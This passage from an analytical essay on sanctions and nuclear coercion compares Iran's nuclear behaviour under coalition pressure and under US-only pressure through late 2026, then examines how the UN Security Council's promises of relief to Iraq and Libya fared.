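Sanctions imposed without a coalition can also concentrate economic power in the hands of the government they were meant to weaken. Sabatini and Isard find such cases in their study of sanctions outside the UN. But sanctions do not always have this effect. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that monarchies and governments built around one ruler, which depend more on money from abroad, withstand sanctions less well than military and single-party governments.

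Dursun Peksen's *Better or Worse?* (2009) compared countries between 1981 and 2000 and found that sanctions were associated with more government abuses, such as torture, political imprisonment and killings. The association was stronger for joint sanctions than for unilateral ones. Some of this may be another selection effect, since coalitions may form against governments that were already becoming more violent.

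Repression comes closer than lost output to measuring a government's fear, because a government that feels secure has less need to repress. But it mostly reflects fear of the government's own people. The statistics don't show whether rulers who are crushing protests over food prices feel safe from invasion or believe that foreigners are behind the protests.

### Whether citizens rally round their government

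Leaders under sanctions often claim that foreigners are attacking the whole nation. A coalition might make this claim more convincing because more countries take part, or less convincing because many governments are harder to dismiss as one old enemy. Biersteker and van Bergeijk cite Russia as a country where sanctions rallied people round the government. They expect this effect to be especially likely where citizens approve of the policy the sanctions target and the government controls the media. Nuclear programmes can be popular, so proliferators may benefit from the effect.

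Results from survey experiments are less consistent. Timothy Frye, in *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion* (2019), gave some Russians information about Western sanctions and compared their answers with those of others. The information did not increase support for the Russian government, but it lowered opinions of the countries imposing the sanctions. People reacted more strongly to Russia's annexation of Crimea, the reason for the sanctions, than to the sanctions themselves.

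In *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (2018), Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Yotam Margalit studied the European Union's 2015 decision to label goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank. The decision increased Israelis' support for hardline policies and their hostility towards Europe. In an accompanying experiment, Israelis read about sanctions that varied in type and sender. They were likely to support concessions only when a key strategic ally imposed a complete boycott.

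This suggests that the identity of the sender can matter more than the number of senders, much as China's vote should be more informative to North Korea than Japan's. But pressure from a friendly country could change minds either because people trust its motives or because they need its support. The first explanation supports the idea that a diverse coalition reassures the target, while under the second the pressure is a mild form of encirclement. The experiment also concerned a democracy with a powerful protector, and a dictatorship that regards most of the coalition as hostile may react quite differently.

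Public opinion bears only indirectly on the decision to race for a bomb. Whether or not a leader is popular, he may believe that foreign governments plan to kill him or be confident that they don't. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that officials who fear for their lives if they comply will take risks, including gambling that the sanctions will never take full effect. This is close to what the encirclement view means by desperation. It depends on what the leader expects to happen after giving in, which can't be inferred from the size of the coalition or the damage to the economy.

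## Iran under joint pressure and under American pressure alone

Iran faced pressure from a broad coalition until 2015 and then, from 2018, mainly from the United States. It kept the same system of government and the same nuclear programme throughout, so its case comes closest to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of pressure. If pressure from a coalition reassures its target, Iran should have been more cautious before 2015 than after 2018. If it instead makes the target feel trapped, Iran should have taken its biggest risks around 2012, when it was most isolated.

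The best measure of Iran's risk-taking is how much uranium it enriched and to what level. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas to separate the uranium-235 from the rest. Power reactors usually need uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while bombs need about 90%.

The first steps take the most work. Starting from 1,000 atoms and ignoring losses, the centrifuges must remove about 810 unwanted atoms to reach 3.67%, another 155 or so to reach 20%, and another 23 to reach 60%. After that, removing only four more gives weapons-grade uranium. A country with a stock of 60% uranium is therefore much closer to a bomb than one might expect from the percentage.

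### Seven years of growth under UN sanctions

The United States pressured Iran alone in the 1990s, with little effect. According to Millar and colleagues, a 1996 law that threatened foreign companies doing business in Iran angered the European Union, while Iran found other trading partners in Europe and Asia. Other governments became more willing to help after 2002, when Iranian opponents of the government revealed unreported enrichment work.

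Britain, France and Germany began with negotiations. In October 2003 Iran promised them that it would suspend enrichment, and a year later it extended the suspension to related work. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. European diplomacy doesn't fully explain Iran's caution that year, because the United States had just invaded neighbouring Iraq.

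In 2005 Iran offered to limit itself to about 3,000 centrifuges under inspection, but the Europeans insisted that it have none. That August, as Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president, Iran resumed part of the nuclear work it had suspended. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006.

Resolution 1696, adopted that July, demanded that Iran stop enriching but imposed no penalty. In December, resolution 1737 banned nuclear-related trade with Iran and froze the assets of people and companies in the programme. Resolution 1747 added an arms embargo the next March, and the Council widened the sanctions in 2008. Resolution 1929, adopted in June 2010, barred sales of heavy weapons to Iran and urged governments to inspect Iranian cargoes and watch Iranian banks. Russia and China voted for all these resolutions.

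Iran kept adding centrifuges. It was running a single group of 164 in April 2006, and it had about 3,000 by the end of 2007, more than 8,000 in late 2009 and about 19,000 in late 2013, of which only about half were enriching. In February 2010 it began enriching some uranium to 20%, saying that it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Iran did not slow its program, even if the Russian and Chinese votes convinced it that the coalition's aims were limited, as they should have on the hopeful view.

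For most of these years the sanctions were also mild, which fits the third view, since the coalition needed Russian and Chinese votes. The heavier ones came from the United States and Europe. At the end of 2011 Congress threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments for Iranian oil, with exemptions for countries that reduced their purchases. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012. SWIFT, the Belgian network through which banks send payment instructions, disconnected many Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. Millar and colleagues think the Security Council still mattered because its approval gave European governments the legal and political authority they needed to join in.

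Iran did not rush to build a bomb at this point, although the encirclement view implies that it would have. In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that he would draw a red line at the amount of uranium enriched to 20% that Iran needed for a bomb. Iran kept its stock below that amount by converting part of it into material for reactor fuel, and it kept admitting inspectors to its enrichment plants. Fear of an Israeli attack may explain this better than any reassurance from the coalition. But Iran was careful while isolated, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that isolation by itself makes a government desperate.

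### Limits in exchange for relief

The European Union had long offered to suspend its sanctions if Iran suspended enrichment, but Ahmadinejad's government had refused. Millar and colleagues attribute the breakthrough to the growing effect of the sanctions and to the 2013 election of Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to end Iran's isolation and improve its economy.

The American position had changed too. In secret talks in Oman, which began before Rouhani's election, American officials let Iran know they could accept some enrichment under strict limits. In November 2013 Iran and the P5+1 reached an interim deal. Iran stopped enriching to 20%, diluted or converted its 20% uranium gas and stopped adding centrifuges, in return for sanctions relief worth about $7 billion. Both sides also agreed that a final settlement would include a limited enrichment programme. Iran had asked for much the same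 thing in 2005, when it had no centrifuges enriching uranium. By the time of the 2013 deal it had installed 19,000 centrifuges.

Iran and the six powers announced the final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), on 14 July 2015, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023* (2023). Iran shut down two thirds of its centrifuges and reduced its enriched uranium by 98%, shipping most of the excess to Russia. The agreement let it enrich uranium to at most 3.67% with about 5,000 centrifuges and keep up to 300 kg of enriched uranium. American officials estimated that Iran would now need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months.

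In exchange, the United Nations and the European Union lifted their main nuclear sanctions, and the United States suspended its penalties on foreign companies. Iran's oil exports rose back above 2 million barrels a day in 2016.

Pressure from a coalition has achieved more than any other pressure on Iran. Russia took the uranium, European and Asian companies bought the oil, and the Security Council endorsed the terms. But the United States made the concession that allowed the deal, in private meetings with Iran. This fits the third view's claim that the target needs to hear from whoever can end the pressure.

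### American sanctions after 2018

President Trump withdrew from the JCPOA in May 2018 and restored the American sanctions, a policy known as "maximum pressure". IAEA inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. The United States now demanded, among other things, an end to all enrichment and changes to Iran's missile programme and its regional alliances. The other parties stayed in the deal. Millar and colleagues report that 13 of the Security Council's 15 members refused when the United States tried to restore the UN sanctions in August 2020.

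This lack of support did little to reduce the damage to Iran's economy. European governments wanted to keep trading with Iran, but their banks and companies feared American penalties. Iran's currency lost more than 60% of its value in the first year. Its oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in spring 2018 to less than half a million in mid-2019, a steeper fall than the coalition had caused.

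Iran nevertheless kept to the deal for a year while the Europeans looked for ways to protect their trade with it. In May 2019, Rouhani began to break the limits one by one. His government announced the steps in advance, usually spaced them about two months apart, and offered to reverse them in return for sanctions relief. By July Iran had exceeded both the 300 kg limit on its stockpile of enriched uranium and the 3.67% limit on enrichment. In November it restarted enrichment at Fordow, a plant built inside a mountain. In January 2020, two days after an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani, it dropped the limit on centrifuges. Because Iran published a schedule for these early breaches, they look more like bargaining, aimed largely at Europe, than panic.

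Iran's next steps were more serious. In November 2020 assassins killed its leading nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and parliament passed a law ordering more enrichment. Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021. It began enriching to 60% that April, days after an explosion at its Natanz enrichment plant that it blamed on Israel.

By then President Joe Biden had reopened negotiations, and the European Union was leading the talks between Iran and the six powers. Iran's nuclear programme continued to advance, and The Iran Primer's *Timeline* concludes that both Trump's pressure and Biden's diplomacy failed. By November 2021 Iran had 17.7 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, up from 10 kg in September, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس*, a Persian report on the IAEA's findings.

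In June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg, which Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said was enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Between those dates Iran added about 10 kg a month on average, or one bomb's worth every four to five months.

| | Centrifuges | Enriched uranium | Oil exports (barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2006, before UN sanctions | 164 running | Almost none | About 2.5 million |
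| Late 2013, height of joint pressure | About 19,000, half of them running | About 7,000 kg at up to 5%, 200 kg at 20% | About 1.1 million |
| 2016 to early 2018, under the JCPOA | About 5,000 running | Up to 300 kg at 3.67% | Over 2 million |
| Mid-2019, American pressure alone | About 5,000 running | Just over 300 kg, at up to 4.5% | Under 0.5 million |
| June 2025, before the strikes | Thousands more, many of faster designs | 440.9 kg at 60%, several tonnes at lower levels | About 1.5 million, mostly to China |

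The oil figures are estimates because Iran hides many of its sales. The uranium weights before 2025 are for uranium gas, about a third of which is fluorine.

Joint pressure did not stop Iran from expanding its enrichment capacity, but while that pressure lasted, Iran enriched uranium to no more than 20%. After 2018, under American pressure alone, Iran came much closer to weapons-grade material, although it had more diplomatic support than in 2012 and China eventually bought most of its oil. This fits the hopeful view better than the encirclement view, if nothing else had changed.

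### Attacks in the middle of negotiations

Trump reopened talks with Iran in his second term. Oman mediated the first round on 12 April 2025, according to The Iran Primer. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told CNN that after five rounds the two sides had planned a sixth for 15 June (interview summarised in Iran Front Page, *Iranian FM urges diplomacy, says nuclear technology is indigenous*, 2025). Israel attacked on 13 June, the day after the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later.

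These strikes did more damage than Israel's raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor. They destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one that inspectors had never seen, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They also ended the inspections that other governments had relied on to know where Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, then accepted limited inspections under an agreement that Araghchi and Grossi signed in Cairo that September. Later that month Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions over Russian and Chinese objections, and Iran stopped carrying out the agreement.

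In January 2026 Trump told Iranians protesting against their government that help was on its way. From then until the end of February, American officials sometimes gave their aim as regime change and sometimes as nuclear disarmament, according to The Indian Express's *US-Iran MoU* (2026). PBS's *A timeline of tensions over Iran's nuclear program* (2026) reports that the United States also prepared for a new round of talks in Geneva while assembling its largest fleet of warplanes and other aircraft in the region for decades. On 28 February, two days after the talks were scheduled, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Their opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

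Iran retaliated against Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which before the war carried about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied gas. Iran had now come under attack during negotiations twice in nine months. The second time, the attackers killed the man who would have had to approve any concession. That must have made it harder for his successors to believe that giving up the programme would save them.

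### A deal between two governments

Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April and then mediated a 14-point memorandum, which Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), both governments promised not to attack or threaten each other. Iran repeated that it would never acquire nuclear weapons and agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The two governments left enrichment and the details for a final deal, due within 60 days unless both agreed to extend the deadline.

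The United States promised to lift its naval blockade within 30 days and to let Iran sell oil immediately. A final deal would end all sanctions and include a plan to provide at least $300 billion for reconstruction. The transcript published in *Iran live updates* (Brennan, El-Bawab and Shalvey, 2026) shows that Washington couldn't deliver all of this alone, because regional partners would have to help with the reconstruction and the sanctions included the Security Council's.

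The memorandum supports the third view in one respect. The P5+1 took twenty months to get from an interim deal to a final one, whereas the United States could lift its own blockade and sanctions almost at once. But it could restore them just as quickly, and it did so within a month.

The dispute began over shipping. Iran believed the memorandum gave it the right to manage traffic through the strait and perhaps to charge tolls after 60 days. The United States disagreed and set up another route along the coast of Oman, and Iran attacked ships that used it, according to WTOP News' *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (2026). The two sides first exchanged fire about two weeks after the deal was announced, and heavier American strikes began on 7 July. Within days the United States had also revoked the oil waivers and restored the blockade. Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of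 understanding still alive?* (2026) reports that each government said the other had broken the agreement first.

On an Iran International podcast, the analyst Jonatan Sayeh suggested that Iran's leaders had gambled on a limited American response that would leave them most of the economic benefits. The historian Arash Azizi pointed to hardliners who feared that two months of normal shipping would end Iran's hold over the strait. Either explanation could be true even if the government believed it had other choices.

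The memorandum also allows a rough test of the idea that leaders find it easier to yield to an international coalition than to a rival. If so, the JCPOA should have met less resistance in Iran than the memorandum, a deal with the United States alone. Turani (2026), in *Tehran's familiar battle lines return over deal with US*, finds that the reactions were very similar. Both times, militants threatened to kill the negotiators, some of the same politicians led the opposition, and the supreme leader gave guarded approval. Ali Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, said that he had permitted the memorandum despite holding a different view. The coalition's participation in the JCPOA did not noticeably protect Iran's negotiators from accusations of surrender.

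The Indian Express's *The Iran-US MoU ends today* (2026) reports that the memorandum lapsed on 17 August with most of its points already violated. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

### The deadlock of November 2026

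By November the two governments were exchanging proposals through Qatar and Pakistan. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), Vice President JD Vance wrote to Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, proposing direct talks. On 12 November Trump told Vance to focus on domestic matters and said the United States didn't need a deal.

The United States wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its enriched uranium and not enrich again, according to a senior source quoted by Al Arabiya and cited in the Hindustan Times. NDTV Profit's *Iran's Foreign Minister Araghchi Outlines US Deal Terms, Dismisses Any Agreement* reports that Iran has set seven conditions for reopening the strait and that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, rejected them as unacceptable. The conditions include an end to the blockade and a formal declaration that the war is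 over.

On 13 November the IAEA told its members that it did not know where Iran's uninspected enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. It had also observed regular traffic at the tunnels near Isfahan where it believes Iran keeps its uranium enriched to 60%. This does not prove that Iran is making a bomb. But without inspectors, a secret attempt to build one would be much harder to detect than in 2012, so the lack of evidence for one is less reassuring.

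At the end of the month, Araghchi said there was no progress to report. Trump told American troops victory was near and named a site called Pickaxe Mountain as a target if the United States attacked again, according to Israel National News' *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*.

### How far to trust what Iran's leaders say

Researchers have no captured Iranian archives like those that reveal what Saddam Hussein said in private, so they must rely mainly on public statements, which have often been a poor guide to what Iran did next. Ahmadinejad compared resolution 1929 to a used handkerchief that belonged in the dustbin, but the sanctions of the next two years hurt Iran badly. In February 2013 Ali Khamenei publicly rejected talks with the United States while it was, as he put it, pointing a gun at Iran, but Iranian and American officials met in Oman the following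 month.

Araghchi's warnings about nuclear weapons should be read with the same care. In late 2024 he told the Guardian that Iranians were debating whether to change their nuclear doctrine, because they had done what other countries asked and had not received the promised sanctions relief. VietNamNet's *Iran đe dọa sẽ sở hữu vũ khí hạt nhân* reports that he added that restoring UN sanctions would convince people a change was necessary. The sanctions returned in September 2025. JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile* reports that more than a year later, after a second war, he said that "for now" the doctrine had not changed. He may have exaggerated the risk in 2024 to deter the Europeans, or he may be hiding a change now.

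A government's statements deserve more weight when they match actions that hurt it. After the strikes of June 2025, Araghchi said that the NPT "has protected neither us nor our nuclear program", according to News' *Iran* (2025). A week later, Pezeshkian signed the law that suspended cooperation with inspectors, which exposed Iran to more sanctions. In February 2026, Araghchi said that Iran did not fully trust the United States because it had attacked during negotiations, according to Tiền Phong's *Iran sẵn sàng cả biện pháp ngoại giao và quân sự* (2026). The second attack soon showed that this distrust was justified, whatever his motive for expressing it.

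Araghchi made his clearest statement about assurance in a November 2026 interview. "What is the point of reaching an agreement today," he asked, if it "is violated two months later and war resumes?" In terms of the first inequality, he was saying that q had risen to equal p. If Iran's leaders fully believed this, they would have no reason to negotiate. Yet in the same interview he said that they could find a formula for the 60% uranium, as long as it stayed in the country. He probably fears another broken deal, but stressing that fear also helps him ask for better terms.

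The question also leaves out Iran's part in the collapse of the June deal. He has been inconsistent about his own offers. In the same interview he said a plan to reopen the strait in two days was no longer on the table, but on 29 November he said it still was, according to a Hindi report by Amar Ujala (2026).

Iran's refusal to send its uranium abroad may be more revealing than any of these remarks, because in 2015 it agreed to do that. Rejecting terms it once accepted is one of the signs of desperation described earlier. But Iran's main enrichment plants are in ruins, so the uranium is one of the few things it has left to bargain with, and a calm government might keep it for that reason.

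### What else differed between the two periods

The comparison is imperfect because more than the number of countries applying pressure changed. American power caused much of the economic damage in both periods. Many buyers gave up Iranian oil in 2012 because the United States had threatened their banks, and the fall in exports after 2018 shows how much damage it could do without other governments' consent. The coalition mattered less for the damage it added than for its authority and for members that could offer Iran goods and markets in return.

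The demands changed as well.

| Period | Who applied the pressure | Demand on enrichment | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2013 | Coalition | Stop | Expanded |
| 2013–2015 | Coalition | Limit it | Accepted limits |
| 2018–2020 | United States | Stop | Complied with the old deal for a year, then expanded |
| June 2026 | United States, after joint attacks with Israel | Leave it for the final deal | Signed, then clashed over shipping |

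Iran expanded its nuclear programme when it faced demands to end enrichment, whether they came from a coalition or from the United States alone. It accepted lasting limits only when it could keep some of its centrifuges. Its response therefore tracked the size of the demand more closely than the number of states making it. The record includes no case of the United States acting alone in peacetime and offering from the start to accept limited enrichment.

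Rouhani's election could explain some of the success in 2013, although the sanctions probably helped him win. But he was still president when Iran broke the JCPOA's limits and when it began enriching to 60%, so his election can't explain what happened after 2018. He accepted the limits in return for sanctions relief and abandoned them after the relief stopped, though by late 2020 parliament was forcing him to do so.

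Israel's actions are harder to discount. In both periods it sabotaged the programme and, by most accounts, killed scientists. But Iran moved to 60% enrichment within days of an attack at Natanz, and had returned to 20% soon after Fakhrizadeh's death. Some of the escalation after 2018 was probably a response to Israel rather than to American sanctions. Iran had also become better at enrichment. It could not have made 60% uranium in quantity with the few centrifuges it had in 2006, so its lower enrichment levels in the coalition years partly reflect its limited capacity.

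The United States was also not entirely alone after 2018. European governments worked with Biden from 2021, condemned Iran at the IAEA and restored the UN sanctions in 2025. By then Russia and China opposed the pressure, so Iran faced a Western bloc. On the hopeful view, Russian and Chinese consent should have reassured Iran most.

The hardest problem in comparing the two periods is their order. Iran faced the coalition first, before anyone had broken a major nuclear deal with it. When it faced American pressure after 2018, it had complied with such a deal for more than two years and then lost much of what it had received in return. We can't tell from Iran alone how much of its later behaviour came from facing mainly one power and how much from having seen that power abandon an agreement.

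## Whether a coalition can promise to stop: Iraq and Libya

Like Iran, Iraq and Libya made nuclear concessions and then lost what they were promised in return. Both came under Security Council sanctions between 1990 and 1992 and later gave up their banned weapons. Western forces then helped to overthrow both governments. Their experience matters for the hopeful view because a target that doubts a coalition's promise has no reason to feel calmer when thirty governments make it.

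### Why strength makes a promise hard to believe

In 2010 the political scientist Todd Sechser called this problem "Goliath's Curse". Once a target has given in, a strong coercer can easily come back for more. Suppose, with invented figures, that each concession costs a government 10 and that fighting would cost it 40. After every concession the coercer returns with another demand of the same size with probability r. The expected cost of giving in is then

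10 + 10r + 10r² + … = 10/(1 − r).

If r is 0.2, the government would lose 12.5 by giving in, so it gives in. If r is 0.8, it would lose 50 that way and less by fighting, even though the coercer is demanding only 10 today.

Sechser thinks weak states resist to earn a reputation for toughness, which might discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues have a simpler explanation, that such a state expects more demands whether or not it gives in. Sechser proposes that the coercer compensate the target, but Pauly objects that a bribe does nothing to reduce the target's suspicion.

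A survey experiment by Cebul and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of these effects. In it, 1,028 Americans imagined a dispute with China and rated how much they believed its threats and assurances on five-point scales. Making China the stronger side lowered belief in its assurances by about 0.2 points but raised belief in its threats by about 0.4, so on balance respondents were more willing to give way. Telling them that China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam raised belief in its assurances by about 0.3 points and had no clear effect on belief in its threats.

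Power therefore helped the coercer in this experiment, contrary to what Goliath's Curse might suggest. But the typical respondent initially thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat more credible. When a target already takes the threat for granted, as Iraq did after 1991, more power adds little to the threat's credibility and may still make the coercer's promise to stop less credible. A record of restraint would help more, but a coalition assembled for one crisis has no record, so the target will probably judge it by its leader's.

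### What extra members do to the promise

In Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, doubt about relief is a type of commitment problem, meaning that one side can't bind itself to keep its word. His book describes three ways in which even a sincere coercer can end up punishing a target that complied:

- It has tied one punishment to several demands, so giving way on one of them brings no relief.
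- A partner with demands of its own punishes the target anyway.
- The target's confession reveals something new, and the coercer becomes more hostile.

A coalition adds to the first two problems, as described earlier, and more governments hear the confession. But it can also include states that want less from the target than the leader does, which Pauly calls partners because they will accept any settlement that satisfies the leader. If the leader later breaks the deal, partners may still honor it, which reduces the target's losses. Pauly calls states that want more than the leader potential spoilers.

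Whether partners or spoilers matter more depends on who has to agree before the pressure stops. Suppose that each state independently makes the right decision 90% of the time, punishing a target that defies and sparing one that complies, and that the punishment does the target 100 units of harm. The target complies only if the last column, (p − q) × C, exceeds what the programme is worth to it.

| Who decides | Punished after defying (p) | Punished after complying (q) | (p − q) × C |
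|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Five states; sanctions stay until all agree to lift them | Almost 100% | 41% | 59 |
| Five states; sanctions lapse unless all agree to renew them | 59% | Almost 0% | 59 |
| Five states; a majority decides | 99% | 1% | 98 |

A target that values the programme at 70 complies when one state or a majority decides, and holds out when any of the five members has a veto. A coalition can therefore make a better promise than a single state, but only if no single member can block relief. In reality, allies tend to make the same mistakes. The strongest member can also ignore the vote and punish the target by itself, which raises q in the last row back to about 10%.

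### How relief for Iraq came to depend on Washington

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council adopted resolution 687. It barred Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 km, and sent inspectors to enforce the ban. The trade embargo imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait stayed in place.

The resolution did set out how the embargo could end. Under paragraph 22, other countries could buy Iraqi oil again once the Council agreed that Iraq had met the weapons demands. Paragraph 21 was vaguer. The Council would regularly review the ban on sales to Iraq in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices". Both kinds of relief needed the Council's agreement, so the United States could veto either one, as in the table's second row.

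The United States soon added a condition that was not in the resolution. In May 1991 Robert Gates, President Bush's deputy national security adviser, said that all possible sanctions would remain until Saddam Hussein was gone. A leader can give up weapons in exchange for sanctions relief, but Saddam had no reason to give up power when the relief would go to his successor.

### How Iraq disarmed without proving it

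According to Pauly, Saddam at first told his scientists to resume their nuclear work, but then changed his mind because resolution 687 carried the threat of renewed war. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of the weapons and equipment it had not declared, along with records that could have proved the destruction. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, had successfully argued for telling the inspectors only what they already knew. Iraq's leaders expected the inspections to be short.

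Recordings of Saddam's meetings show how quickly he lost hope of sanctions relief. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in exchange. His complaint was premature, since Iraq was still hiding the extent of its past work. But he made it in private to his own officials, so it is better evidence of his beliefs than a speech would be.

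In *The Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer examines why Iraq didn't make clear that it had disarmed. A government that has cheated and now wants to comply must decide how much to admit. If it admits too little, it still looks guilty, but a full confession shows how well it lied before and may convince inspectors that it is hiding more. Iraq's bureaucracy made this harder because officials were afraid of angering Saddam with disclosures, even when they had permission to make them.

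Pauly accepts this account but thinks it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. He thinks the coercers had also given Iraq good reason to fear that honesty would bring more punishment. The two explanations are compatible, because a frightened official has even less reason to speak up when the country would gain nothing from it.

When Kamil defected to Jordan in August 1995, Saddam's government had to assume he would tell the inspectors everything, so it had little left to protect by keeping quiet. Within two weeks Iraqi officials had moved boxes of weapons documents to Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. Iraq also admitted that it had put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads. In 2004 the CIA concluded that this had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. But at the time, the admissions convinced Western governments that Iraq was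 an expert deceiver, as Iraq had feared from the start.

### What the divided Council did for Iraq

France and Russia wanted to lift the sanctions gradually as Iraq complied, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. On the hopeful view, members like France and Russia should have reassured Iraq, and to some extent they did. In May 1995 Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, advised Saddam to admit that Iraq had once had a biological weapons programme. He argued that France and Russia could not defend Iraq while its account had such a large gap. That July, Iraq admitted to the programme, but not yet to having made weapons.

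Saddam also tried to exploit the split by force. In October 1994 he had moved troops towards Kuwait, hoping that France, Russia and China would use the crisis to secure sanctions relief. The coalition held together and he backed down. Hope of help from these governments encouraged Iraq both to disclose more and to take this risk, but they could not deliver relief in either case.

American politics also made it hard to promise Iraq relief from sanctions. Lee Feinstein, a former State Department official, told Pauly that Congress would have reacted furiously to any large loosening of them. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The next year Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions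 without inspectors", and in August 1998 he stopped cooperating with the inspectors. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq that December.

Even a believable promise might not have made Iraq fully open. After his capture, Saddam told his American interrogator that he had feared looking weak to Iran, which gave him a separate reason to leave some doubt about his weapons. Pauly also concedes that his theory doesn't explain why Saddam let inspectors return in November 2002, when he had little reason to trust the United States. Saddam may have thought that even a small chance of avoiding an invasion was worth taking.

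The policy largely succeeded in disarming Iraq, and Kittrie counts the country among the cases where sanctions held back a nuclear programme. American teams that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons. But disarming didn't save Iraq's government. According to Pauly, President George W. Bush was saying privately by March 2003 that American forces would enter Iraq even if Saddam left.

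### The promise the Council kept to Libya

The Council did better with Libya. In 1992 it banned arms sales to Libya and flights to and from the country because Libya would not hand over two men suspected of the Lockerbie bombing. It later froze some Libyan funds and restricted sales of oil equipment. According to Hurd's account, described earlier, Libya used the Council's own language of fair procedure to win over other governments. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity resolved that its members would stop observing the flight ban that September unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country.

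The two governments then agreed to a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law. Resolution 1192, adopted that August, provided that the sanctions would be suspended as soon as the UN secretary-general reported that the suspects had arrived. Unlike resolution 687, it required no further vote, so no member could delay the suspension.

The Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, still feared that the trial was a way of attacking his government. Nelson Mandela and Saudi diplomats mediated, and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan passed on a written assurance that the trial would not be used to undermine the Libyan government. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the sanctions were suspended the same day.

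This is good evidence that a coalition can make a promise its target believes. But it was an easier promise than the one Iraq needed, because Libya was giving up two men and a wide coalition was already losing patience with the sanctions.

Lifting the sanctions permanently did require a vote, and members again disagreed about the terms. In August 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the bombing and agreed to pay up to $10 million for each of the 270 people killed. France, which had wanted less from Iraq than the United States did, then threatened to block the vote until relatives of the people killed in the 1989 bombing of a French airliner received more money. France won better terms, and the resolution passed that September, with France and the United States abstaining.

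### A weapons deal made in private

Libya had bought centrifuges and a weapon design for its nuclear programme from the black market run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, credited the invasion of Iraq for Libya's decision to disarm. Cheney often pointed out that Libya announced it days after American soldiers captured Saddam. Pauly finds that the capture nearly had the opposite effect. Gaddafi had been ready to make the deal, hesitated when he saw Saddam on television, and went ahead only after another phone call with the other side. Both the invasion and the capture made the threat more believable, and each time Gaddafi responded by asking for assurances.

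Pauly attributes the deal to three ways of providing them:

- From 1998 the UN sanctions concerned Lockerbie and the American sanctions concerned weapons, so Libya could settle one dispute at a time.
- Secrecy kept out Israel's leaders and the American officials most hostile to a deal.
- American and British intelligence officers showed the Libyans how much they already knew, so confessing would not reveal damaging new secrets.

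Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock (2005) also stress that the United States had stopped demanding regime change and was asking only for a change of policy. But much of the evidence about the talks comes from American and British participants, who have reason to praise their own diplomacy, and Libya's official archives may not have survived the 2011 war.

The Libya deal fits poorly with the hopeful view, because two governments made it without the rest of the Council. UN sanctions had helped to isolate Libya, but privacy and the small number of negotiators made the promise easier to believe. This supports the third view, although one success does not show that a single state's promises last.

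### Gaddafi's fall and North Korea's lesson

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces attacked them. The Arab League asked for a no-fly zone. On 17 March the Council adopted resolution 1973, which authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, while Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained.

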